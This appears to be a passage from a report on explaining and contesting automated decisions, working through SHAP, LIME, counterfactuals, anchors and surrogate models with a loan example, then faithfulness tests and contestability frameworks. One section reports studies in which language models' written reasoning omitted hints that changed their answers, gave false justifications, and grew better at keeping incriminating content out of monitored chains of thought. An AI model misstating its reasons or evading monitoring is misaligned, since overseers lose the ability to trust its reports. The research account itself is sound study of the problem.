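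The slope is correct for small changes, but an applicant might use it for a large one. Based on the slope, removing both missed payments would raise her probability by 0.254, to 0.45, and she would still be refused. The model's output would be 0.55, which is an approval, because the curve steepens towards 0.5. A larger neighbourhood would give different slopes, and nobody has established the right size. The ICO warns that small changes in the scale can produce very different explanations.

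Lundberg and Lee showed that a particular choice of weights, loss and penalty makes LIME's regression produce Shapley values. LIME's usual settings produce different values, so "feature attribution" in an assurance case could refer to either LIME coefficients or Shapley values.

### What would change the decision, and what would not

A counterfactual explanation identifies different inputs that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as a way to explain decisions to the people affected without describing the model's internal logic. The method searches for an alternative application x′ that gets the desired output y′ while staying as close as possible to the original x:

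minimise over x′, with λ as large as necessary: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the distance d penalises changing the application. The analyst increases λ until the output is close enough to the target.

The refused applicant has several counterfactuals, as well as some changes that would not be enough:

| Change to her application | New score | Decision |
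|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 0.2 | Approved |
| One missed payment | −0.6 | Refused |
| Income of 68 | 0 | Refused; income must exceed 68 |
| Debt ratio of 0 | −0.4 | Refused |
| One missed payment and a debt ratio of 0.1 | 0.2 | Approved |

She could not get the loan by reducing her debt alone, however much she reduced it. She couldn't have learned that from her SHAP values, which show only that debt lowered her score.

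Which counterfactual is closest depends on how the lender measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, the typical distance of people's values from the median. But applicants average 0.5 missed payments, so more than half of them may well have none. The median absolute deviation would then be zero, and the lender would need another scale to avoid dividing by zero. If one missed payment counts as one unit, and so does 10,000 euros of income, clearing her record is a change of 2 units and raising her income to 68,000 euros is a change of 2.8. If a unit of income is 20,000 euros, the income change is only 1.4 units and becomes the closer one.

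Wachter and colleagues tried their method on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance test scores. For each of five students, they looked for a counterfactual, meaning changes to the inputs that would give an average prediction. Their first distance measure gave nonsensical results, including fractional and negative values for race, which is coded as 0 or 1. They then restricted race to those two values and rescaled the other inputs. For one white student, the counterfactual was a test score of 34.0 instead of 39.0. For a black student, it was being white and having a test score of 33.5 instead of 28.0.

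The black student's counterfactual shows that the prediction depended on race. The white student's counterfactual leaves race unchanged, but his prediction may still have depended on it, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the inputs that affect a decision. Similarly, "you would have been approved with no missed payments" is true for the loan applicant but leaves out the debt ratio that also lowered her score.

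Anchors reverse the question by looking for part of an application that is enough to keep the decision the same whatever the rest contains. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, describe them as local, "sufficient" conditions for a prediction. An anchor is an if-then rule that the applicant satisfies, and its precision is the share of similar applications satisfying the rule that get the same decision:

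precision(A) = E[ 1(f(z) = f(x)) ], for applications z sampled from those that satisfy rule A

The analyst sets a minimum precision, often 95%. *MAnchors* (2025) defines the result as the rule that applies to the most cases while meeting that minimum with high probability. Checking every possible rule would take too long, so the software builds a rule one condition at a time and samples applications to estimate its precision.

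Suppose similar applicants have incomes of 30 to 50 and debt ratios of 0.4 to 0.6. The rule "two or more missed payments" then guarantees refusal, because even the strongest applicant who meets it, with an income of 50 and a debt ratio of 0.4, scores −0.7. The guarantee depends on these ranges, since the refused applicant would get the loan if her income were 80.

With a 95% minimum, the software would choose the rule "one or more missed payments". If applications are spread evenly over the range, the model refuses about 99% of applicants with exactly one missed payment and everyone with more, so this broader rule meets the minimum and covers more people. The rule is still false for someone with an income of 50, a debt ratio of 0.4 and one missed payment, who scores 0.1, so a letter based on it should not describe it as a guarantee.

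In a 2018 user study, Ribeiro and colleagues found that people using anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new cases more accurately and with less effort than people using linear explanations or none. *Nothing Else Matters* reports simulations on models made of 400 decision trees, in which anchors were more precise than LIME at every level of coverage. The paper acknowledges that the models behaved simply over much of the data, which favoured anchors.

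An anchor that explains a refusal doesn't tell the applicant how to get approved. If one missed payment were removed from her record, the anchor "two or more missed payments" would no longer apply, but with a score of −0.6 she would still be refused. The Alan Turing Institute illustrates anchors with a rule for loan approvals and presents such rules as conditions that applicants can act on, which makes sense when meeting the conditions leads to approval.

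### Surrogate models

The techniques so far concern one decision at a time. A surrogate model usually covers many. The analyst collects the complicated model's outputs for a large set of cases and trains a simple model, such as a short decision tree, to reproduce them. The ICO suggests using R² to measure the fit:

R² = 1 − Σ (f(x) − g(x))² / Σ (f(x) − f̄)²

f is the original model, g is the surrogate, and f̄ is the original model's average output. A value of 1 means the surrogate matches every output, while 0 means it does no better than predicting the average for everyone.

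The lender might summarise its model for new staff as "refuse people with two or more missed payments and approve everyone else". This rule correctly predicts the applicant's refusal, but it would be wrong if her income were 80. It also wrongly predicts approval for someone with an income of 20, the same debt ratio and no missed payments, who scores −0.8. The lender could add conditions to fix such errors, but each condition makes the summary harder to remember.

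A surrogate can also match a model's outputs well while using different inputs from the model. Rudin's example is an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which built a linear model of COMPAS scores that included race and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. The surrogate could still show that scores differ between groups, which may matter in itself, but it can't establish which inputs COMPAS uses. Rudin would call such results summaries of predictions rather than explanations.

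### From a technique to a property claim

The Alan Turing Institute maintains a catalogue, TEA Techniques, to help teams find evidence for assurance cases. The institute's *Technique Evaluation* defines a technique as a method for producing a tangible piece of evidence, such as a metric or a report. This includes documentation standards and organisational processes as well as SHAP and LIME. According to Ecosyste.ms' *TEA Techniques*, a copy of the project's description, the catalogue had 92 techniques under six goals, one of them explainability. Each entry has a description, example uses, limitations and further resources, according to the institute's *Project Information*.

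A team could pick a suitable technique from the catalogue, apply it correctly, and still write a bad property claim. "We used SHAP" names an activity. It would be true even if the results were unreadable or nobody had looked at them. The property claim has to be about what the results show, and the techniques support different claims:

| Technique | Question | Answer for the applicant | Property claim it could support |
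|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | How does the model calculate any score? | The formula gives −1.4 | Staff can reproduce every score from three inputs, three weights and a constant |
| SHAP | How far did each input move this score from the average? | Income −0.5, debt −0.4, missed payments −1.2 | For each refusal, the lender can show each input's contribution relative to a named reference group |
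| LIME | How does the output respond to small changes near this applicant? | About −0.127 in probability per missed payment | Near each refused applicant, a linear model approximates the probability to within a stated error |
| Counterfactual explanation | Which different inputs would have led to approval? | No missed payments, or an income above 68 | Each refusal letter describes at least one application that the model would have approved |
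| Anchors | Which inputs were enough for refusal among similar applicants? | Two or more missed payments | The rule in each letter leads to refusal in at least 95% of applications within a stated range |
| Surrogate model | Which simple rule roughly reproduces the decisions? | Refuse at two or more missed payments | The rule agrees with the model on a stated share of applications |

The reference groups, ranges and error limits belong in these claims or their context, because changing them can change the answer. P2 covers whether the results are accurate.

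The choice of technique also depends on the audience. In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues link explanation methods to people's reasons for wanting explanations. An auditor who wants to know how the lender treats applicants in general would learn little from one person's SHAP values. Sheh warns in *SHAP and the Reason for Explanation*, slides for US insurance regulators, that a SHAP estimate is valid only for the specific case. The applicant, though, may have no use for a surrogate that is right about most people but wrong about her.

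### Language models

All these calculations rely on a short list of inputs. Suppose the lender instead asks a language model, a system that generates text in response to text, to approve or refuse the applicant based on her bank statements and a covering letter. The analyst must then decide what counts as an input before attributing any part of the decision to it.

For text, LIME removes words and measures how the output changes. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on an older, simpler kind of model that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The model was 94% accurate on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Attribution can therefore be useful for text, because it can reveal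 problems that an accuracy figure doesn't show.

Attribution becomes harder with long documents. The lender's three inputs have eight possible subsets, while a 500-word letter has about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, so the analyst can test only a tiny sample. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes the same difficulty for anchors made of words, which the software builds one word at a time from the best candidates so far. The analyst also has to choose a number to explain, such as the probability that the model's answer begins with "refuse". A high attribution for "missed" would not show whether the model had correctly read "never missed a payment". Rudin makes a similar objection to image explanations that show which part of an image a network uses but not how it uses it.

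Internal analysis might help with this. Researchers record the numbers inside the network while it processes text, look for patterns that accompany a concept, and then alter those patterns to see whether the output changes. They need to test the effect because a pattern can accompany the concept of a missed payment without affecting the decision. If suppressing a pattern turned most refusals into approvals, the lender could claim that the pattern influences refusals. An auditor might find that useful, but the claim would depend on whether the researchers had labelled the pattern correctly, and it would explain little to the applicant.

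The model's own stated reasons are much easier to read. The lender can ask the model why it refused the applicant and may get a clear paragraph about her missed payments. But the model generates that paragraph the same way it generates its other text, so the paragraph could be plausible without describing what led to the refusal. In the draft ISO/IEC specification's terms, it might be a justification and not a rationale. The ICO warns that systems which explain themselves can mislead people or give false reassurance, especially when they seem humanlike. On its own, a stated reason supports only the claim that the system provides reasons.

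The lender can test the stated reason by removing the missed payments from the bank statements, leaving everything else unchanged, and running the model several times, since its output may vary. If the output is still a refusal, the missed payments cannot be the whole explanation. If it changes to an approval, the lender has a counterfactual explanation that doesn't depend on the model's description of its own reasoning.

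A safer design would use the language model only to extract the applicant's income, debt ratio and missed payments from the documents, then use the original formula to make the decision. The model could still extract a number incorrectly, but the applicant could check all three against her own records, and the model could affect the decision only through those numbers.

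## Whether an explanation is faithful to the model

An interpretation technique can give the lender a clear but inaccurate explanation of its model. P2 is the claim that the explanations are faithful, meaning that they accurately describe what the model does. In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) want explanations to reflect a model's true reasoning so that challenges are correctly directed and lead to better corrections.

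Suppose the lender wrote to the applicant that it had refused her because she had been in her job for less than a year. That explanation would be unfaithful because the model has no input for employment. If she proved that she had held her job for ten years, her score would still be −1.4. The explanation is nonetheless plausible, since lenders care about job security, and it is stable if everyone in her position gets the same letter. The refusal itself might even be correct, if she would have failed to repay.

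Conversely, a faithful letter can describe a refusal based on a clerical error, so P2 gives no assurance that refusals are right.

Stability, which Leofante and colleagues call robustness, needs more care. They warn that without it, two people with similar inputs could get drastically different explanations. Sometimes the model is responsible for the difference. For example, a decision tree might refuse people earning under 40,000 euros because of their debts and people earning more because of their missed payments. Applicants on 39,900 and 40,100 euros would then get different reasons, both of them true. LIME, however, samples altered applications at random, so two runs can give the same applicant different sets of numbers. The model hasn't changed between the runs, so at least one set must be inexact.

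### Testing an explanation against the model

To test an explanation, an analyst can remove the inputs it ranks highest and check whether the output changes as much as the explanation implies. The lender's formula needs a number for every input, so she has to replace each removed value with another. If she replaces each of the applicant's inputs in turn with its average, the score rises by 0.5 for income, 0.4 for the debt ratio and 1.2 for missed payments. These are the SHAP values with their signs reversed. If she uses zero instead, the score falls by 2.0 for income and rises by 1.0 for the debt ratio and 1.6 for missed payments. These are the terms of the formula, again with their signs reversed. Each explanation therefore gets a perfect result when the test uses the same replacement values as it does.

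Removing part of an input can also create inputs that the model would not normally receive, such as an applicant with no income and a debt ratio of 0.5. In text, it can change the meaning. For example, deleting "never" from "I have never missed a payment" gives the model false information.

Retraining avoids some of these problems. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes the Remove and Retrain test, in which the analyst retrains the model with and without the inputs that an explanation ranks highest. If those inputs mattered, the model should do worse without them. Krishna and colleagues object that people often use explanation methods on models they can't access, let alone retrain. The retrained model is also a different model. If debt and missed payments usually go together, a model retrained without missed payments could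 rely on debt and lose little accuracy, even though the original relied heavily on missed payments.

Another approach is to replace the model's learned weights with random numbers and run the explanation method again. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend on what the model learned. This test is good at catching useless methods, but passing it does little to show that a method is faithful. A method that reported each of the lender's weights with the wrong sign would pass, because its output would change whenever the weights did.

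Analysts can also test a method on a model whose workings they already know. They could use the lender's formula, since anyone can compare an explanation with its three weights. Krishna and colleagues point out that this kind of ground truth is usually missing when people need explanation methods. A method that works on a formula with three inputs may fail on a neural network with thousands, and the failure is hard to detect without already knowing how the network works.

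Krishna and colleagues also cite research showing that people can manipulate explanation methods to produce misleading explanations, so a reviewer should ask who chose and configured the method.

### Disagreement among attribution methods

If no single test settles whether an explanation is faithful, comparing several methods may not settle it either, because they often disagree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Most didn't expect the numbers to match, because LIME and SHAP measure different things, but they did expect the methods to agree on the most important inputs, their order, and the direction of their effects.

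Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of top-ranked inputs that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = |top k inputs of A ∩ top k inputs of B| / k

Stricter versions also require the shared inputs to have the same rank, the same sign, or both. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of inputs.

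The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets: COMPAS records with 7 inputs per defendant, German loan applications with 20 inputs each, news articles, and photographs. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP (a way of estimating SHAP values), and four that use the gradient, which is how steeply the output changes with each input. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data, possibly because more inputs allow more rankings. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

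LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90 when they scored large patches of a photograph. But two gradient methods that scored individual pixels, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, had a correlation of 0.001.

It would be easy to conclude that most of these explanations are false, but the loan model shows that this doesn't follow. Three standard methods give the following results for the refused applicant's score:

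| Method | Income | Debt ratio | Missed payments | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient: how fast the score changes with the input | 0.05 | −2 | −0.8 | Debt ratio |
| Gradient × input: the input's term in the formula | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1.6 | Income |
| SHAP: the contribution relative to the average applicant | −0.5 | −0.4 | −1.2 | Missed payments |

Each method picks a different input as the most important. The first two produce opposite rankings, and SHAP gives income a different sign from the others. Every number in the table is correct, but the methods measure different things. The gradient ranking also depends on the units, since income would have a weight of 50 if the lender recorded it in millions. Good methods can therefore disagree on the top inputs even when the model is fully transparent, contrary to what the data scientists expected.

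Krishna and colleagues' measures can't distinguish this kind of disagreement from error. They found that the methods disagreed at least as much about neural networks as about logistic regression. They suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods may go wrong in different ways. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from mistakes.

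People who use the methods don't seem to have a good way to resolve disagreements between explanations either. In a further study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Agreement between explanation methods would be weak evidence of faithfulness even if it were common. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This might make a model easier to work with, but a developer who trains for agreement can no longer present that agreement as independent evidence that the explanations are faithful.

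### What the impossibility theorems prove

Applicants and analysts often want to use an attribution to predict what would happen if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that methods that are both complete and linear, including the popular SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can't reliably support such predictions. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the person and its average output for a reference group. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function.

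Suppose the lender replaced the straight line for income with a curve, and that half its reference group earns 30,000 euros and half earns 70,000. Two possible curves would add the following amounts to the score:

| Income (thousands) | 30 | 40 | 45 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve A | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.25 | 3.5 |
| Curve B | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.75 | 2.5 |

Both curves add 2.0 for the applicant, who earns 40,000 euros, and an average of 2.5 for the reference group, so her SHAP value for income is −0.5 and her total score is the same under both. But earning another 5,000 euros would raise her score under curve A and lower it under curve B, and she cannot tell from her SHAP values which model she faces.

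Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this. An analyst sees only the attributions and has to decide between two accounts of how the model behaves near the applicant, for instance that more income helps or that it hurts. Sensitivity is the chance that she detects harm when more income hurts, and specificity is the chance that she correctly reports no harm when more income helps. Both refer to the worst case among all the models that fit each account. The theorem states that:

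specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignored the model and tossed a coin would have a 50% chance of being right in either case, and no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee a better chance.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary around the applicant's value, and some of the reference group must lie outside the range that the analyst is asking about. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with different behaviour outside it. Reasonably large neural networks meet the second assumption. The lender's formula doesn't, because it gives income the same weight of 0.05 for every applicant.

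To see how common the worst cases are, Bilodeau and colleagues studied a family of very simple one-input curves and proved that, under certain conditions, the attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of them. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit approvals. They used several methods to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output more, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. They checked these predictions by running each network on altered copies of the same example. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

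In the experiment on raising and lowering inputs, the researchers predicted an increase whenever the attribution was above a threshold. This is a common but crude way to read attributions. The applicant's SHAP value for income is −0.5 although more income would help her, because she earns less than average. Analysts can recover a linear model exactly, as Bilodeau and colleagues say, but with SHAP they have to divide −0.5 by her difference from the average, −10, to get the weight of 0.05. A more careful reading might have improved the experimental results for networks that are nearly linear, but the theorem would still apply, because it covers every rule that uses only the attributions.

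Despite the theorem, the applicant's −0.5 is still a true comparison with the average, as SHAP defines it, but treating it as a prediction would be a mistake. Gradients also remain reliable for sufficiently small changes, and an analyst can always change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model responds to small changes in ten inputs, with no false alarms and over 90% sensitivity, provided that the model's output can't change too abruptly. By their formula, five runs would be enough for a single input. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this works much better for a few named inputs than for every pixel in an image.

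According to a more recent preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every input in order, which differs from Bilodeau and colleagues' meaning. Suppose that debt and missed payments usually go together, and that retraining a lender's model shifts its reliance from mostly debt to mostly missed payments without changing its accuracy. A faithful ranking would have to change after retraining, so it couldn't be stable. The lender could avoid the contradiction by not ranking the two inputs against each other. Software has checked the proof, but that doesn't establish how often lenders will face the problem. The result also doesn't prevent the lender from describing one fixed model faithfully, as long as the lender doesn't promise that the ranking will survive retraining.

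### Whether a language model's stated reasons match its behaviour

A language model can write out reasons for its answer, and reasoning models write a long series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two early experiments on such text. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that superficial cues in a prompt could determine a model's answer while its written reasoning gave other reasons for it. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short or put mistakes into it and found that models could still reach the correct answer, so the written steps were apparently unnecessary.

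Most later studies use a test that would be easy to adapt to loans. Suppose a language model approves an application. The lender then adds a note that a senior colleague expects a refusal, and the model refuses. If the model's written reasons mention only the applicant's debts, they leave out the note, which changed the decision.

Anthropic researchers used this method in 2025 with multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's only 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to use the hints, but their reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Instead, the models often produced false justifications for the wrong answers, according to a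 Brazilian news report, *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (Exame, 2026).

Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights. He put 498 questions to each model without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. He counted a hint as influential if the answer changed to the one it suggested, which happened in 10,276 of the cases he went on to assess. He used another language model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, which it did in 69.7% of cases overall, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

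The rate also depended on the type of hint. The reasoning acknowledged hints about unauthorised access to the answers 79.4% of the time, hints citing an expert's opinion 53.9%, and hints citing the model's own supposed earlier answer only 35.5%. The last figure comes from 650 cases, the fewest for any of the five hints compared. Some of those answers might have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge.

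DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, his criteria may have been looser, and the model may have changed, so the difference isn't good evidence of progress. His companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), shows how much the criteria matter. A search for key phrases classified 74.4% of the 10,276 cases as faithful. Adding a panel of language models to judge the unclear cases raised the figure to 82.6%, while a single judge with a stricter standard gave 69.7%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the panel method and seventh by the strict one.

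Some researchers think that checking whether an explanation mentions a hint is the wrong test. Exame reports that Zaman and Srivastava (2026) found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) argued, and *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* repeats, that existing tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another and don't examine what happens inside it.

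Ordinary questions can also reveal unfaithful reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for cases in which a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions and supports each answer with a different argument. It reports rates of unfaithful reasoning as high as 13% for models in commercial use, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. These two models omitted most of the hints in Anthropic's study. The results are compatible because contradictions expose only some kinds of unfaithfulness, but a developer could make its model look faithful or unfaithful by choosing between the tests.

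By a rough keyword count, Young found that the chain of thought mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, but the final answer mentioned it in only 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but the prompts asked only for a choice between four answers, so a short reply that doesn't mention the hint isn't surprising. Still, a lender that tested only the chain of thought wouldn't know whether the final answer it sent applicants in a refusal letter was faithful.

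Developers mostly discuss written reasoning as a way to catch dangerous behaviour, which they call monitorability. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because reasoning can reveal planned sabotage without giving every cause of a decision. OpenAI's statements became less confident during 2026. In March, its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' limited control over their reasoning as reassuring, because it makes the reasoning harder to manipulate. In September, *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The evidence came largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

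By November, OpenAI researchers expected models to become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they became more capable, according to *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They studied how well models can reason without writing anything down and how well models can control what they write. They acknowledge that these are imperfect substitutes for measuring monitorability itself.

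Written reasoning can even make a reviewer worse. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model checked records of another's violations. The checker missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI didn't publish the number of records or explain the result, and in other experiments reading the reasoning helped. But the lender would be taking a risk by assuming that a reviewer given more explanation will make fewer mistakes.

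### Evidence that would support P2

For the loan model, the lender can check every explanation exactly. An auditor who doesn't trust the lender's documents could submit a few test applications to the system that makes the decisions. If the system returns only probabilities, she can recover the scores with z = ln(p / (1 − p)). An application with zero for every input should score −0.8. Changing only the income to 40 should add 2.0, changing only the debt ratio to 0.5 should subtract 1.0, and changing only the missed payments to 2 should subtract 1.6. Making all three changes gives the refused applicant's inputs, which should score −1.4. The letter is faithful to the model if it reports those same amounts for income, debt ratio and missed payments.

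A few test applications can't rule out a special rule, such as one that applies only to incomes above 90,000 euros, so the auditor should read the code too. She should also check that nothing outside the model affects the decision. If the lender rejects some people before the model runs, or lets staff override it, a letter can describe the model perfectly and still give the wrong reason for a refusal.

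A large neural network doesn't allow an exact check of this kind, because anyone can read its weights and still not know what they jointly do. The Turing Institute's digital twin pattern requires explanation methods that are "sufficiently representative of the actual underlying architecture", which leaves the developer to decide what is sufficient. A lender with such a network would do better to replace P2 with narrower claims that it can test:

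| Claim | Evidence | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Every change that a letter describes as enough for approval is enough | A run of the changed application through the model before the lender sends the letter | The effect of anything the letter leaves out |
| For income changes of up to 10,000 euros, the explanation gives the right direction in at least 95% of refusals | Repeated runs across that range for a random sample of refusals | Larger changes, and changes to several inputs at once |
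| When one of a listed set of factors changes a language model's decision, the letter mentions it in at least 95% of cases | Runs with and without each factor, and a check of the final letters | Factors that nobody thought to list |

If the model gives the same output each time, the lender can check the first claim by running the model once more, so the claim can be as certain for a neural network as for the loan formula. The other two claims are statistical. If the lender checked 300 randomly chosen refusals and found no errors, it could be about 95% confident that the true error rate was below 1%. There could still be nearly 100 unfaithful letters among 10,000 refusals, and the lender would need a new sample after retraining the model. The applicant also can't tell from the error rate whether her own letter is one of the exceptions.

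## What makes a decision contestable

Suppose the applicant reads in a faithful letter that two missed payments took 1.6 off her score, but she has never missed a payment. P4 is the claim that she can now contest the refusal. Researchers use "contestability" for anything from the information in one letter to a way of running a whole project, so the lender has to decide what P4 means before it can collect evidence for it.

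### Contesting, recourse and the case for using a model

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the narrowest definition. It calls a decision contestable if the person affected receives information that gives her a basis for demanding its revocation. "Revocation" is shorthand for several remedies, including a review, a correction and a rerun of the procedure.

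They distinguish contesting from recourse, which is a person's ability to get a better decision in future by changing their own circumstances. The lender could tell the applicant that she would qualify with an income above 68,000 euros. That is true of the model, but if the missed payments are a clerical error, she would have to earn at least 28,000 euros more a year to make up for the lender's mistake. With a correct record, she would have scored 0.2 and got the loan on her present income. Recourse presupposes that the refusal was sound, while someone who contests a refusal suspects that it wasn't. Huang and Grote call the relationship cooperative in recourse and adversarial in contesting, since an organisation may lose trust or face liability if a decision subject finds its mistake.

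Recourse is about a future decision and contesting is about a past one, but both can use information about the past or the future. An applicant planning her next application needs to know what counted against her in the last one. An applicant contesting a refusal might cite an upcoming policy change that the lender has already approved.

Huang and Grote also distinguish contesting a decision from justifying the use of the model. Justification concerns everyone the lender assesses, and the lender has to provide it, with evidence from experts that the model is reliable and its use legitimate. To contest a decision, the decision subject has to find the error. If the model is right about 95% of applicants, the lender has a good argument for using it, but an applicant can accept that argument and still maintain that she is one of the other 5%.

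Their definition refers to information rather than explanations because some useful evidence isn't an explanation. Knowing that the model was very uncertain about her might help the applicant's case, but it wouldn't tell her why the lender refused her. They also assume, for simplicity, that no human takes part in the decision. If a loan officer saw the probability of 0.20 and made the final choice, the applicant would need to know how the officer used it, since people can misuse a good prediction or compensate for a bad one.

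### Enough to trigger a review, enough to overturn

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for an applicant's evidence. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it is enough to start a review, and the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. They adopt the triggering standard, so the evidence only has to show a serious possibility of error. What evidence meets either standard depends on the legal framework or the customs of the field.

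Suppose the applicant finds a bank statement proving that she made one of the two payments on time. This error in the lender's record should trigger a review, but it isn't enough to overturn the refusal, because with one missed payment her score is −0.6. She would have to disprove both missed payments to reach 0.2.

A lender that demanded the second kind of evidence before opening a review would turn her away even though she had proved an error in her record. That seems a bad rule, because she can't complete the inquiry without records that the lender holds. The clerk who entered one payment wrongly may well have entered the other wrongly too. The drawback of a lower standard is that the lender will carry out more reviews that change nothing.

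P4 should therefore cover both stages. The lender could promise to review the case of anyone who gives a specific reason to doubt an input, and to reverse the refusal whenever the corrected inputs give a score above 0. If it promised only reviews, it could review every challenge, never reverse a refusal, and still keep its promise.

### How far contestability extends

A letter could satisfy Huang and Grote's definition even if the lender had no appeals process. They call information a "basis" for a demand because a person's ability to contest also depends on background conditions, such as legal protections. P4 is a claim about what applicants can do, so it must also include an appeals process.

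*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on contestable AI published from 2016 to 2021 and gives a much broader account. It defines a contestable system as one that is open and responsive to human intervention throughout its life, including its design. It lists five features: safeguards against harmful behaviour, interactive control over decisions, explanations, ways to request human review, and tools for outside scrutiny. It also lists six development practices, including assessing likely harms in advance, debating design choices with the people affected, and third-party oversight. Under this account, borrowers could have disputed the weight of −0.8 on missed payments before the lender refused anyone.

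That would be valuable, because an appeal comes only after a refusal and usually deals with one person at a time, while a bad weight affects everybody. But Huang and Grote argue that much of this belongs to the justification for using a model. They prefer to keep justification separate from contestability, because information that justifies a model for a whole population may be no use to someone disputing her own result. The narrower boundary works better for P4, because otherwise a lender could offer evidence of design workshops with borrowers instead of evidence that it ever corrects a refusal.

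The lender should still adopt much of what Alfrink and colleagues require of the appeal itself. Drawing on several legal scholars, they argue that a person can review the file again without hearing a challenge to the decision. The decision subject must be able to make arguments about her own case, and someone must answer them.

### Norms and formal arguments

Some of those arguments will be about facts, such as whether the applicant missed a payment, and others will be about what the lender ought to count. Suppose she missed two payments eight years ago, but the lender's policy is to disregard anything older than six years. The record and the arithmetic are correct, and the letter is a faithful account of the model's output, yet the refusal is wrong. She can show this only by appealing to a norm outside the model, in this case the lender's policy.

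Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer built their framework for contesting algorithmic decisions around norms from outside the system. As Alfrink and colleagues report, an explanation that supports contesting should cover both how the system reached the decision and why the organisation considers it good. Without an outside norm, people would in effect be judging the system's decisions by its own standard. Henin and Le Métayer add that a formal proof of compliance may be possible for a system with an unambiguous specification, but statistical tests suit machine learning better.

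Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, make the same distinction with a loan. "We took your age into account" may accurately explain a refusal, but it doesn't justify the refusal under anti-discrimination law. The lender would have to show that it followed an acceptable policy, for instance that borrowers must finish repaying before they retire. (This is a stricter use of "justification" than in the draft ISO/IEC specification, where any information sufficient to choose the decision counts.)

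Dignum and colleagues propose conducting the dispute as a formal dialogue in which the two sides take turns presenting arguments. A decision subject can argue from values, norms, factual errors, a misapplied norm, a wrong classification, similar cases or counterexamples. The organisation opens by asserting its decision, and the decision subject can simply assert the opposite, which forces the organisation to give a reason. She can then attack that reason or present a stronger argument for a different conclusion, and the exchange continues until one side has no strong enough reply and loses.

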